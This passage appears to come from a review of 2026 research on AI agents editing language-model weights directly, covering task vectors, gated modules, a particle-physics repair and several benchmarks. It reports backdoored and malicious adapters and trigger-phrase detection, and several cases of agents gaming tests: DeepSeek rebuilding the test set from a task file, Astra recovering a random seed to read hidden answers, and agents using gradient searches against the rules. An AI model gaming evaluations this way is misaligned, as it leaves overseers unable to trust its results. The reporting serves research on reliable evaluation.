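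When the poison was present throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs. It relied on a few rarely used tokens whose vectors were trained in one model and untouched in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary. When the poison came only in a short extra round of training, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in six. It mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early, and it never found the keyword.

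A second audit used four adapters that each gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a persona. Two were harmless, including one that explains everything as if to a child, and two were malicious, a habitual liar and a scammer. Each trial showed Astra one harmless and one malicious adapter, and it picked out the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do at least as well only about 1 per cent of the time. But every trial drew on the same four adapters, and one of Astra's main clues was that the harmless ones were largest in the later attention layers. With only two adapters of each kind, that difference could easily be an accident of training. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did.

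Astra failed on adapters that misbehave only after a keyword. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 attempts at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at another, and it did not name the keyword or the behaviour in any of the 64. LoRAcles have had some success at describing triggers, but only after training on many labelled adapters. If the shop had bought an adapter for its chatbot from a stranger, Astra's reading might be a reason to inspect the adapter more closely, but the shop still would not know what to look for.

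## Controlled trials of tasks and skills written into weights

The first demonstrations of weight-space programming gave editors different levels of access, as *WeightBench* (2026) points out, and often did not show whether a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning would have worked as well. Three trials from November 2026 compare edits with other methods and repeat the runs, making it easier to tell a reliable method from a lucky attempt.

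The trials also help to distinguish three kinds of edit that all count as writing a concept into a network. If the shop wants its chatbot to answer in French and the model can already write French, the edit only has to trigger that ability. If the shop wants it to calculate instalment plans and the model can't do the arithmetic, an editor can add a separate module for that and leave the rest of the network unchanged. But if the chatbot treats every message with a spelling mistake as spam, the editor has to change how the model represents misspelt messages.

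A good prompt can reveal whether the model had the ability before the edit. Switching off a module should restore the old behaviour exactly. A changed representation should also affect parts of the model that the editor never worked on, such as the part that generates replies.

### A task vector behind a gate

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested whether editor models can change the weights of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that it does tasks for which it normally needs examples in the prompt. The editors were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 494 million weights. The six tasks were giving antonyms, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number.

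For each task, the editor got 16 examples, Python access to the weights and 50 forward passes. The software rejected code that used gradients or optimisers. Skianis and Likas then tested the edited model on more than 100 new items and repeated each task with three different sets of examples.

The test prompt is just "Input: hot" followed by "Output:". The unedited model usually copies the input, and it scores close to zero. With the sixteen examples in the prompt, it scores 89.3 per cent. Earlier researchers had found that examples like these shift the residual stream at the prompt's last token by nearly the same amount whatever the query. The average shift is the activation task vector:

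t = average of (activation with examples − activation without examples).

Adding t to a run without examples makes the model behave much as it does with examples. The vector for antonyms is roughly the same for "hot" as for "tall", so it can't contain the answers. It specifies the task, and the rest of the network already stores the fact that the opposite of hot is cold.

In most runs, the editors measured this vector and wrote it into the weights. Nobody had told them about it, but they often used the term "task vector", so they were applying published research rather than rediscovering it.

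The smallest edits stored the vector in a few hidden units that had hardly ever fired before. In Qwen's MLP layers, a unit has two sets of input weights, g and p, and adds

silu(g·x)(p·x)u

to the residual stream, where silu is a smooth relative of ReLU. The editor finds a key k whose match s = k·x is about 1 at the end of an "Input/Output" prompt and about 0 elsewhere. It then sets g and p to αk, and u to t/(α·silu(α)), where α is a constant that sets how sharply the unit responds. The unit now adds

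(s·silu(αs)/silu(α))t.

With α = 5, this gives:

| Match s | Share of the task vector added (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 |

The unit thus acts as a steering vector with a gate, so it avoids the problem with the shop's "apologetic" bias, which affected every message. Skianis and Likas found that adding the task vector without a gate nearly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, while adding it with the gate left perplexity unchanged. Each unit requires three vectors of 896 numbers, and this kind of edit typically used four units.

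### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks. The column for all runs scores unfinished runs as the editor left them.

| Method | Runs finished | Finished runs (%) | All runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | – | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
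| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Low-rank adapter | All | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | All | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Gated unit written by a script | All | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Implicit rank-one update | All | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Opus 5.5 ranks above fine-tuning when only finished runs count, but below it when unfinished runs are included. Gemini's figures also depend on a second attempt with more turns. It finished one run in six with the 80 turns the other editors had, so Skianis and Likas gave it 150. Fable's average rises when its two unfinished runs are included, because both left the model very good at adding seven, though one also raised the model's perplexity from 17 to 874. None of the differences between the editors and fine-tuning on the sixteen examples is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

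The script builds the same kind of gated unit without a language model. It did about as well as the editors on antonyms and capitals but almost always failed at arithmetic. The editors did better because they changed their approach when the task vector didn't work. One past-tense run clearly triggered an existing ability. Fable found a wording that the unedited model already answered correctly, then edited the weights so that the test format had the same effect.

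The implicit rank-one update averages Dherin and colleagues' prompt formula over the sixteen queries. Its failure fits their conclusion that one fixed update generally can't replace a prompt. Skianis and Likas caution that a better implementation might score higher. They also didn't test the patches that Mazzawi and colleagues developed for this purpose.

### What the editors already knew

In 34 of 69 runs, the editors added to the sixteen examples by typing in others from their own knowledge, usually dozens. These covered between 0 and 98 per cent of the hidden test inputs, depending on the task. Astra typed in none, but in one run on adding seven it calculated the answer for every number from 0 to 999.

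Skianis and Likas therefore repeated the trial but let the editors use only the sixteen examples. Gemini scored 85.8 per cent and Astra 81.0, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 for four kinds of fine-tuning. When they gave the editors' extra examples to the low-rank adapter, its score rose to 90.7. The editors' small lead in the main trial therefore seems to come from their knowledge of the tasks, not from a better way of changing weights.

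That knowledge does let an editor start from a description in words. Skianis and Likas gave Gemini one sentence about each task and sixteen inputs without answers. Gemini supplied the answers itself, and the edited models scored 94 per cent on new items in the 14 of 18 runs that finished, or 83 per cent across all 18. When Gemini could see the test inputs, again without answers, it stored the answers to antonyms, capitals and translations one by one. Those models scored 100 per cent on the inputs it had seen and at most 17 per cent on others, so they would have looked better than the first models without a test on hidden inputs.

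DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of two additional editors with open weights, found a more direct way to pass by opening the file that defined the tasks, rebuilding the test set and checking its edit against that set. Skianis and Likas discarded that run and restricted file access in later runs of both editors.

### New wordings and two tasks at once

The edits worked poorly on prompts in a different format. When "Input" and "Output" became "Q" and "A", the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13 per cent. Putting examples in the prompt still gave 89 per cent accuracy, and the low-rank adapter gave about 60 per cent. When Astra was told that it would be scored on four wordings, its average across them rose from 32 to 78 per cent, but it scored only 21 per cent on five other wordings.

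Most of this happens because the keys respond more to the format than to the task. In the edits with working units, the strongest unit typically had an activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. "Antonym unit" would therefore be a poor label for a unit that also activates when someone asks for a capital in the same format.

It also follows that two edits should interfere. Skianis and Likas combined pairs of edits that each worked alone, and in nine of eleven cases one of the two tasks fell below 8 per cent. They then told Gemini that a model already carried an edit for an earlier task, and gave it the examples for both tasks. Gemini compared the model's weights with the original's and, on two of the three pairs, found keys that activated for both tasks and rewrote them to stay inactive on the new one. The resulting models averaged 91.7 per cent,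 compared with about 84 for fine-tuning on both sets of examples. Each figure comes from one run per pair, but the repair depended on reading the earlier edit correctly.

Finding a recognisable unit in an edit doesn't prove that the unit causes the edit's effect. Skianis and Likas took 47 edits that contained either such units or a simple change to existing units' values, and applied only that part of each edit. In 37 cases, that part kept at least 90 per cent of the full edit's accuracy, and 28 of those edits contained nothing else. Five edits needed both that part and the rest. In the remaining five, all by Gemini, the rest of the edit worked without the units, so an explanation based on the units would have been wrong. The test covers only about half of the finished edits they examined, since the others changed token vectors or other matrices.

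For this model and these tasks, they conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". A larger model gave a different result on one kind of task. Gemini was asked to make Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word, and Gemini wrote the rule itself. It computed the length of every token in the vocabulary, stored the lengths in the token vectors, and used an attention head to add them up. The edited model was right every time, compared with 86 per cent of the time with examples in the prompt and 53 per cent with a low-rank adapter. The edit added a computation, but it changed nearly all of the model's weights to do so.

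### Modules that do nothing until triggered

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add abilities to language models without changing their original weights. The agent wrote new attention heads and MLP units into the existing layers of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights.

A gate multiplies the output of nearly every group of new parts. For example, the gate ReLU(10s − 9) equals 1 when the match s is 1, and exactly 0 when s is 0.9 or less. The smooth unit in the table above would still add 23 per cent of its vector at a match of 0.5. If every gate is 0, the new parts add nothing, so the network computes what it did before.

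Each session had 50 passes of up to 512 prompts. The agent could ask for its score on a validation set but never saw that set's questions or anything from the test set. Before the first session, Rivadeneira Quintero published digital fingerprints of the test sets, the success criteria and the sentences that would report each outcome, so that any later change would be detectable. This prevents an experimenter from choosing a favorable test after seeing the results. It also ensures that failures are counted. In the second stage, 5 of 50 sessions reached their 12-hour limit without producing a module.

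The first stage was addition. In one module, some heads check that the prompt has the expected form and fetch the two digits in the current column. Later parts compute whether there is a carry from the right, and the last layer writes the final digit of the column's sum. The agent could run the model on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten modules solved every test problem up to 30 digits. A low-rank adapter trained on the same kind of practice problems scored 91.5 per cent on problems up to 12 digits, 13.0 per cent from 13 to 20 digits, and zero above 20.

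The modules still have a flaw that the sealed test missed. Consider

123,456,789 + 876,543,211 = 1,000,000,000.

The carry from the last column has to pass through eight columns, each with digits that add up to 9. The modules look back only a limited distance, so a run of five to eight such columns can make them fail. Five given columns all add up to 9 in only about one in 100,000 random sums. The agents disclosed this limit in their reports on their modules, which shows that reading a design can reveal an error that random testing would probably miss.

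In the second stage, the agent added multiplication and six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Its manual described a design that had worked in earlier sessions for some tasks, but for others it gave only what to compute and general advice on building modules. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over the sessions that produced a module.

| Task | Source of design | Unedited, reasoning step by step (%) | With module (%) |
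|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long numbers | Manual | 0.3 | 100 |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | Manual | 18.4 | 99.2 |
| Working out who lies from a chain of statements | Manual | 83.6 | 100 |
| Deciding whether a walk ends where it began | Agent | 80.8 | 100 |
| Evaluating expressions such as "not True or False" | Agent | 87.2 | 100 |

The remaining two tasks are tracking three objects and tracking five. The unedited model did little better than guessing on tracking, even with the method written out in its prompt, so the module didn't just trigger an existing ability. But the manual supplied the tracking module's design, and the agent designed its own modules only for tasks the model could already do fairly well by reasoning. No task in this stage tests whether the agent can design a module that gives the model an ability it lacks.

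Rivadeneira Quintero then combined five modules in one model. Its BIG-Bench Hard score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen. The score is an average over 24 tasks. The combined model is nearly perfect on six and unchanged on the other 18, so the comparison doesn't mean that the smaller model reasons better in general. A similar combination raised Gemma 3 1B's score from 10.25 to 32.86.

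To test for side effects, Rivadeneira Quintero compared the composite with the unedited model at the same numerical precision and found no difference over about a million tokens. The composite runs at a higher precision than the released model, and this alone changes the most likely next word at 237 of every 10,000 positions. A comparison with the released model would therefore have made the modules seem to disturb ordinary text. Four of the 45 single modules failed the test for side effects, and none of those went into a composite.

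The modules depend on the form of the prompt. An early tracking module had a perfect score on the agent's own variations but scored 25 to 31 per cent when the sentences had a different structure. Rivadeneira Quintero reclassified that round as development, told later agents that the structure would change, and ran a new round. Most of the new modules kept their accuracy on rewritten questions, though the lowest score was 76.8 per cent. The agents knew what kind of rewriting to expect, so the new round didn't test the modules on unrestricted wording.

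Part of the sealed test results became visible by accident three times. After the first leak, Rivadeneira Quintero wrote the rule for choosing which modules to combine, and the rule selected the tracking module from the session whose results had been visible. The leak probably had little effect, because that module had tied with three others on validation accuracy and side effects.

An audit found that in 21 of 55 sessions, the agents had used small numerical searches to set some constants, 13 of them with gradient methods, against the letter of the rules. None of the agents fitted weights to the task answers.

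An addition module answers "What is 47 + 85? Reply with only the final number." It doesn't help when the sum is part of a story about someone buying apples, because its gate stays closed. The module that detects liars counts the words about lying and answers according to whether the count is even, so we learn little from it about how the rest of the model represents lying. Such modules pass the specificity test almost perfectly, but the model can't combine them with anything else it has learned.

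### Repairing a representation shared by several tasks

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider study jets, sprays of particles from collisions. OmniLearned, a network trained on more than a billion jets, has a shared body and separate parts, called heads, for classifying and generating jets. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) found that adding one extremely faint photon to a jet could change the network's classification, though it should make almost no difference. At a setting that accepts 80 per cent of jets from W bosons, adding a photon with 0.1 per cent of a jet's momentum reduced that share to 54 per cent.

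They traced the fault to the training data. Two of the datasets came from simulations with different detection thresholds, so very faint neutral particles appeared in only one of them. The network had learned to use these particles to identify which dataset a jet came from. Adding a faint enough photon reduced the probability the network gave to the correct dataset from 99 to 1.5 per cent.

They compared three repairs on the smallest version, which has 3.3 million weights. The first was fine-tuning with an objective designed for the fault. The second used interpretability to guide the edit. They found three attention heads that responded to the faint particles, used sparse autoencoders to find the direction each head detected, and projected that direction out of the weights. In the third, agents built on Opus 5.5 edited the weights with up to 50 queries and no gradients.

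| Repair | Share of the fault remaining | W jets accepted with photon (%) | Response to real changes in the jet | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.11 | 78 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agents | 0.05 | 79 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

The fourth column measures specificity, where 1 means the network responds to real changes as strongly as before. The edit guided by autoencoders is the smallest but dampens those responses the most. It also worked less well on larger versions of the network, where more heads share the fault. In the largest, 0.58 of the fault remained, compared with 0.04 for the agents.

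The agents in the table could request the desired output for any jet but were not told what the fault was. Some other agents got only a description of the fault, and others got a full explanation with code for a rule that removes the faint particles. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues scored each repaired model by its distance from the desired outputs, where 1 is the original model and 0 is a perfect repair. The typical score was 0.33 with the description, 0.12 with the desired outputs and 0.08 with the explanation.

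The explanation thus added little to the final result, though it helped the agents reach it faster. But this understates the value of interpretability, because the desired outputs came from running the original model after applying the removal rule, which depends on thresholds the investigation identified. Someone who only wanted correct classifications could also apply the rule to the data without changing the weights.

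The agents usually built a small detector in an early layer and hid the detected particles from the rest of the network. They mostly didn't edit the heads that the interpretability work had identified. As in Hase and colleagues' experiments on facts, knowing where a fault shows up didn't determine where to fix it.

A detector of this kind resembles an added module, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues checked whether the shared representation had changed too. In the original network, 86 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a W jet with an extra photon came from the wrong dataset, compared with 3 per cent after the agents' repair. They also trained a new head on the shared body to estimate a jet's mass. The photon shifted this estimate by 10.6 GeV (a unit of mass and energy) in the original network, by 1.1 GeV after the agents' repair or the autoencoder edit, and by 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning.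 None of the edits had involved the new head, so the repair must have changed the shared representation.

The repairs worked less consistently on the generating head. All three reduced its response to the photon in the smallest network, but in the medium-sized one, two of the three agent runs left the response as strong as before. Those runs had repaired the classifier well, so testing only the classifier would not have revealed that the fault still affected the generated jets.

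## Benchmarks that score reading and writing together

Each trial in the previous section tested one kind of edit on networks the researchers picked for it. Four benchmarks from November 2026, all responding to Takehi and colleagues' post, instead test language models on many varied tasks. Their scores show which translations between weights and concepts usually work and which hardly ever do.

In *IWIBench* (2026), von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues ask editor models to change the default behaviour of Gemma 3 4B, for example by giving a word a new meaning or making Gemma answer in French. *WeightBench* covers reading networks, repairing them, writing them from scratch, compressing them and recognising impossible edits. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, introduce OpenWSP, which tests whether an agent can work out a small language model's history, make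 specific edits to it and teach it skills such as writing database queries. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built WEBench from much smaller networks that are not language models, such as image classifiers and counters.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Weights in each network | Tools | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
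| IWIBench | 30 | 4 billion | Read and write weights, no code | Up to 64 texts, plus 16 inspections |
| WeightBench | 42 | 2,000 to 7 billion | Python | None, or a metered number |
| OpenWSP | 152 | 360 million to 1.7 billion | Python | 0 to 50 requests |
| WEBench | 210 | Up to 2.4 million | Python | Up to 50 |

All four forbid gradient descent. The figures in the last column are not fully comparable, because a single OpenWSP request can generate up to 512 answers.

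The benchmarks also score side effects differently. Suppose an edit raises the share of correct answers from 20 to 60 per cent but changes a tenth of the answers that should have stayed the same. IWIBench divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and multiplies the result by the share of control answers left unchanged, 0.9, for a score of 0.45. WeightBench multiplies the same 0.5 by e^(−2.23D), where D is the loss on other abilities. If D is 0.1, this factor is 0.8 and the score is 0.40, which penalties for large edits and heavy computation can lower to 0.32. OpenWSP uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no better than the unedited model or, for reading, no better than a guess made without seeing the weights. WEBench records only a pass or a fail.

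### Reading histories, backdoors and labels

Moreira and Lumburovska know the right answers to OpenWSP's reading tasks because they made the models themselves, by fine-tuning, merging or altering public ones. They also shuffled the hidden units and attention heads, which doesn't change what a model computes, so that an agent couldn't identify a model by matching its weights against public files. The table gives the scores of the four strongest agents. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off.

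| Question | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two models has a backdoor? | 97.0 | 64.0 | 49.9 | 31.5 |
| What is the trigger phrase? | 84.8 | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.2 |
| Which two of five text collections was it trained on, and in what proportion? | 63.2 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| What hidden edit did someone make? (free text) | 62.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
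| Which of two models flatters its users? | 49.2 | 66.5 | 42.2 | 5.0 |

The other seven agents scored zero on the question about text collections. Sol's score on trigger phrases is a large advance on the Turing Institute's audit of adapters, in which Astra never named the keyword in 64 attempts. But nine of the 34 reading tasks count twice, with different kinds of access. The averages combine both versions, so they don't show how much an agent learned from the weights and how much from watching the model run.

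The score of 62.3 for describing a hidden edit is limited evidence that an agent can link edits to concepts. The hidden edits were operations such as scaling a group of units, swapping two layers or switching off attention heads, and a full answer names the operation, the layer and the matrix. An agent can therefore get full marks for "someone scaled up some units in the first MLP matrix of layer 12" without knowing what the model now does differently.

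In one WeightBench task, the agent compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and names the concept the model learned, which is closer to reading in the sense used here. Sol averaged 0.928 and Opus 0.744 across the ten reading tasks, but some of those tasks are easier, such as recognising which environment a tiny network was trained for.

WEBench distinguishes between what an agent can work out from a network's weights and what it can't. GPT-6 Astra, the main model tested, passed all 448 attempts in which the weights alone determined the answer. In one task, the network contained six counters, and Astra had to say after how many steps each of the network's outputs would repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, but a single run showed only 1,024. Astra found each counter's period in the weights and combined the periods. For example, counters with periods of 4 and 6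 return to their starting positions together after 12 steps. Astra passed all 20 versions of the task without running the network.

Naming what a network has learned was much harder. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani shuffled the outputs of a classifier for 12 breeds of cat and dog and asked Astra which output stood for which breed. Given three names or none, Astra passed 2 of 12 attempts. It matched breeds to outputs by the similarity of their weights, and swapping one pair of look-alike breeds was enough to fail. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in Ahmed's tests when it separated vehicles from animals but named the wrong ones. The weights can show that two outputs are alike, but to tell which one is the beagle, an agent also needs to know how beagles differ from the other breed in the features the network uses.

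Astra had done better on an early version of this task, passing four of five attempts. In some early tasks, training had left some of the original random weights unchanged. Astra used these weights to work out the seed of the random number generator, regenerated the starting weights and recovered the hidden answers. After the researchers rebuilt the naming task to close this loophole, Astra passed none of five attempts.

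### Writing words, facts and formats

The easiest edits change what the model does with a particular word. In one OpenWSP task, the edited model has to predict "violin" after "ladder" while its other predictions stay the same. Sol scored 98.4 on tasks like this. When the trigger was a two-word phrase, Sol scored 56.8, Sonnet scored 46.9 and every other model scored less than 10. This is probably because a single word already has its own vector, which can serve as the key. A simple detector for "red ladder" that adds the evidence for each word also responds about half as strongly to "red door", so the editor needs a threshold that separates them.

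IWIBench covers a wider range of edits. The table's last column gives the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort, the setting with the highest average. The column before it gives the best score among all ten settings tested, so chance inflates it somewhat.

| Edit to Gemma 3 4B | Example | Best score | Sol, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one fact | Decline to name Italy's capital | 1.00 | 0.67 |
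| Avoid a word | Say "canine" instead of "dog" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Give a word a new meaning | "Saffron" means a cube | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Recode labels | Answer "marble" instead of "negative" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Update a fact | Canada's new prime minister | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Change the default language | Answer in French | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Resist false suggestions | Reject 75 as the sum of 26 and 52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
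| Prefer British or American forms | "Centre" for "center" | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Keep answers to a set length | 20 to 35 words | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | A name with the label "resident" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The edits changed at least some answers that follow from the new meanings. When asked how many flat faces a saffron has, Gemma answered three before the edit and six after it. This is better evidence that the concept changed than if the model had only repeated "a saffron is a cube".

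The editors' methods help explain why edits to words worked better than edits to formats. In Gemma, each token has one row in a large matrix, which the model uses both to represent the token as input and to compute its probability as output. The editors copied, blended or rescaled these rows, or added directions they had measured in the residual stream. All 273 of Astra's successful write operations changed this matrix. A new meaning for "saffron" can go into that word's own row, where it has little effect on text that doesn't involve saffron. The rule "whenever someone asks for a name, answer in JSON" has no such row, because people can ask for a name in many ways.

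Astra's attempt at the JSON task failed for this reason. After the edit, Gemma gave the name in the right format when the prompt began "Identify this person's name", as the practice examples did. But the 64 test prompts asked it to "extract" the name from a note, and Gemma found the correct name each time without ever using the required format.

### Searching for an edit and designing one

An editor can succeed by working out what a change will do, or by trying many changes and keeping the best. Ahmed warns that an improved benchmark score doesn't show which of these happened. OpenWSP allows a comparison because Moreira and Lumburovska set tasks under different rules for four skills (following instructions, writing database queries, calling software tools and playing tic-tac-toe).

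| Rules | Requests to run the model | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design by reasoning about the weights | 10 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| One calculation from activations | 25 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| Search over candidate edits | 50 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 38.5 |
| Anything except gradients | 50 | 73.4 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 26.8 |

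Sol scored nearly twice as high when it could search. Running the model also helped on 14 editing tasks that Moreira and Lumburovska posed with and without that option. Sol's average rose from 55.0 with only the weights to 77.9, and Sonnet's rose from 25.4 to 74.7. Moreira and Lumburovska conclude that the strongest agents succeed mainly by testing candidates.

This matters because an editor can find a working edit by search without understanding it. If each candidate edit independently has a 5 per cent chance of helping, for reasons the editor doesn't know, the chance that at least one of ten helps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50 candidates, it is about 92 per cent. The editor would have a better model but no reliable account of what it had changed, and no way to predict the effect on untested inputs.

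Real editors don't choose their candidates blindly, though. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the weaker agents, changed the model in 98 per cent of its runs, and 84 per cent of its edits scored zero. Sol was also the best designer by a wide margin. The rules differ both in whether an agent can search and in how often it can observe the model, so some of the gap may come from agents having less information to reason with.

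One of Astra's edits in IWIBench mixed the two. Gemma named Pat Gelsinger as the head of Intel, and Astra had to change this to Lip-Bu Tan. After the first edit Gemma repeated itself, and after later edits it answered "Lipman", then "Lip-Lip Ling", and finally the correct name. Astra knew which rows to adjust and could tell from each mistake what to correct, but it couldn't predict the result. It had some idea of the final edit's side effects, reporting that answers about Intel's earlier chief executives might be affected.

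Takehi and colleagues announced their improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B without repeated runs. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide these in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, where they had Astra search three times for an edit that would improve the same model at mathematics.

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First repeat | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
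| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

All three edits changed the second MLP matrix of layer 23, while the original edit had changed layers 15 and 19. Large gains are therefore repeatable but not guaranteed, and the layer a successful search changes is poor evidence of where the fault is. Across 16 searches on two models and seven benchmarks, Astra kept the original weights six times because it couldn't confirm an improvement. This was sensible, because on a medical exam its best candidate for the small model gained 17.2 points on practice questions but only 0.2 on the held-out test.

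WEBench gives the best evidence for design. Astra never ran the network in 570 of its 1,218 passing attempts. But when the answer depended on how a network would treat real data that Astra couldn't see, it failed 41 per cent of the attempts in which it never ran the network, compared with 20 per cent of those in which it did. The tasks in the two groups differ, so running the network may not account for the whole gap.

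In one of these failures, Astra used a plausible design and never tested it. Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier for 20 breeds so that each new class covered two look-alike breeds. In all ten attempts, it averaged the two breeds' rows of weights or used a similar blend. Suppose the rows are (4,0) and (0,4), and a photograph of the first breed produces the features (1,0). The original row gives a score of 4, but the average, (2,2), gives only 2, so the classifier would choose an unrelated class that scores 3. Taking the larger entry in each position gives (4,4) and restores the score of 4. This works because the features are never negative, so the combined row never scores lower than either original row.

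None of Astra's ten layers passed, while the rule of taking the larger entry passes on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found this rule itself and also passed on eight. "Either of these two breeds" is a simple concept, but translating it into weights depended on the sign of the activations, which Astra hadn't checked.

Another WEBench task comes close to testing prediction directly. Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy, without seeing any photographs. When the repairs left the classifier three to six points above or below the required accuracy, Astra passed 2 of 27 attempts. Differences this small would be hard for anyone to predict, but an editor that can't predict them has to test its edits.

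### Whether some edits are impossible

WeightBench includes five tasks in which the agent must recognise and refuse an impossible edit, defined as one that requires knowledge the base model never had. The agent sees these requests mixed with difficult but possible ones, such as repairing a model that can do mathematics but keeps getting stuck in loops. The three Claude models averaged between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as guessing, and Sol scored 0.26.

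Rivadeneira Quintero takes the opposite view of what editors can add, and his agents' arithmetic modules gave models an ability they had lacked. To check that the ability was missing before any editing, he tested the models directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and, for the reasoning tasks, with the method written in the prompt. He called a reasoning skill absent only if no version of the test produced a score more than five percentage points above chance.

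The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they allow different changes. WeightBench limits how much of the existing network a repair can change, and an edit that exceeds the limit scores zero. Rivadeneira Quintero's agents add new heads and units instead. The addition modules contain between 11 and 82 million new numbers, many of them zero, and need their own code to run. In 54 of 55 sessions, the agent left the original weights unchanged.

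A tight limit on how much an editor may change can make an edit impossible. For example, a rank-one update can only add multiples of a single vector to a layer's output. If two new facts need additions in unrelated directions, no single rank-one update can supply both, but two updates can.

The definition in *WeightBench* is too broad as a general rule about knowledge. In one OpenWSP task, agents must teach a model fictional facts, which it can't have learned in training, and make it recall them when the questions are reworded. The three strongest agents each scored at least 95, and they changed existing weights without adding any parts. *WeightBench* does refer to "complex knowledge" and tight budgets, and a few invented facts may not count as complex. But then the boundary depends on how much knowledge the edit has to add and how much of the network it may change, not only on whether the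 model already had the knowledge.

It is also hard to establish that a model lacks a skill. In Rivadeneira Quintero's tests of multiplication with step-by-step reasoning, 59 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers reached the 2,048-token limit. Some of those answers might have been right with a higher limit, although the model got only 0.3 per cent correct on the longer problems. A model that loops can fail such a test even if it has the skill. Still, putting the method in the prompt and checking the answers is a better test of whether the shop's chatbot can calculate instalments than asking an agent to judge from the weights.

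### How much weight the scores can bear

Most of the scores come from very few runs. IWIBench and OpenWSP record one run per task for each editor setting, and WeightBench records two for the Claude models and one for the others. Hu and colleagues' gains of 5 and 29 points on the same task show how misleading a single run can be. Some IWIBench tests also have few questions, with nine each for factual updates, withheld facts and new meanings, and four for British and American forms. Sol's successes at withholding facts rose from two to six to nine out of nine as its reasoning effort increased, but its average on the other nine kinds of edit fell.

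A run can score zero because it was stopped or flagged rather than because the agent tried and failed. In OpenWSP, safety filters stopped 28 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 168 runs, and each counts as zero. Excluding them would raise its overall score only from 8.9 to 10.7, and no other agent's score would rise by more than 0.7. The problem is more serious in WeightBench, where an automatic audit gives zero to any run that may have broken the rules until a person has checked it. The audit flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, and nobody has reviewed them yet. All the scores in *WeightBench* are therefore lower bounds, and Sol's lead over Opus, 0.568 to 0.546 on the tasks they share, could easily disappear. WEBench has the opposite bias, because it excludes 149 of Astra's failures on the grounds that the researchers haven't shown that a permitted solution exists. Counting them would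 lower Astra's pass rate from 83 to 76 per cent.

The networks are small, and nobody knows how the results would change for a commercial chatbot. But the editors are improving quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave 30 of their tests to several other models. Astra had passed 13 of these, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. They had chosen the tests on which Astra did worst and didn't rerun Astra, so part of the improvement may be luck. But the successor passed 14 of the 15 tests that depended on unseen photographs, of which Astra had passed only one.

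For most edits, the benchmarks score the edited model's outputs, not whether a concept in it has changed. A model that predicts "violin" after "ladder" can get a full score even if it would answer "no" when asked whether the two are connected. The format-sensitive units that Skianis and Likas found are a reminder that an edit can pass its test without capturing the concept. A benchmark could test for this by requiring the editor to predict, before running the edited model, which other prompts the edit will affect.
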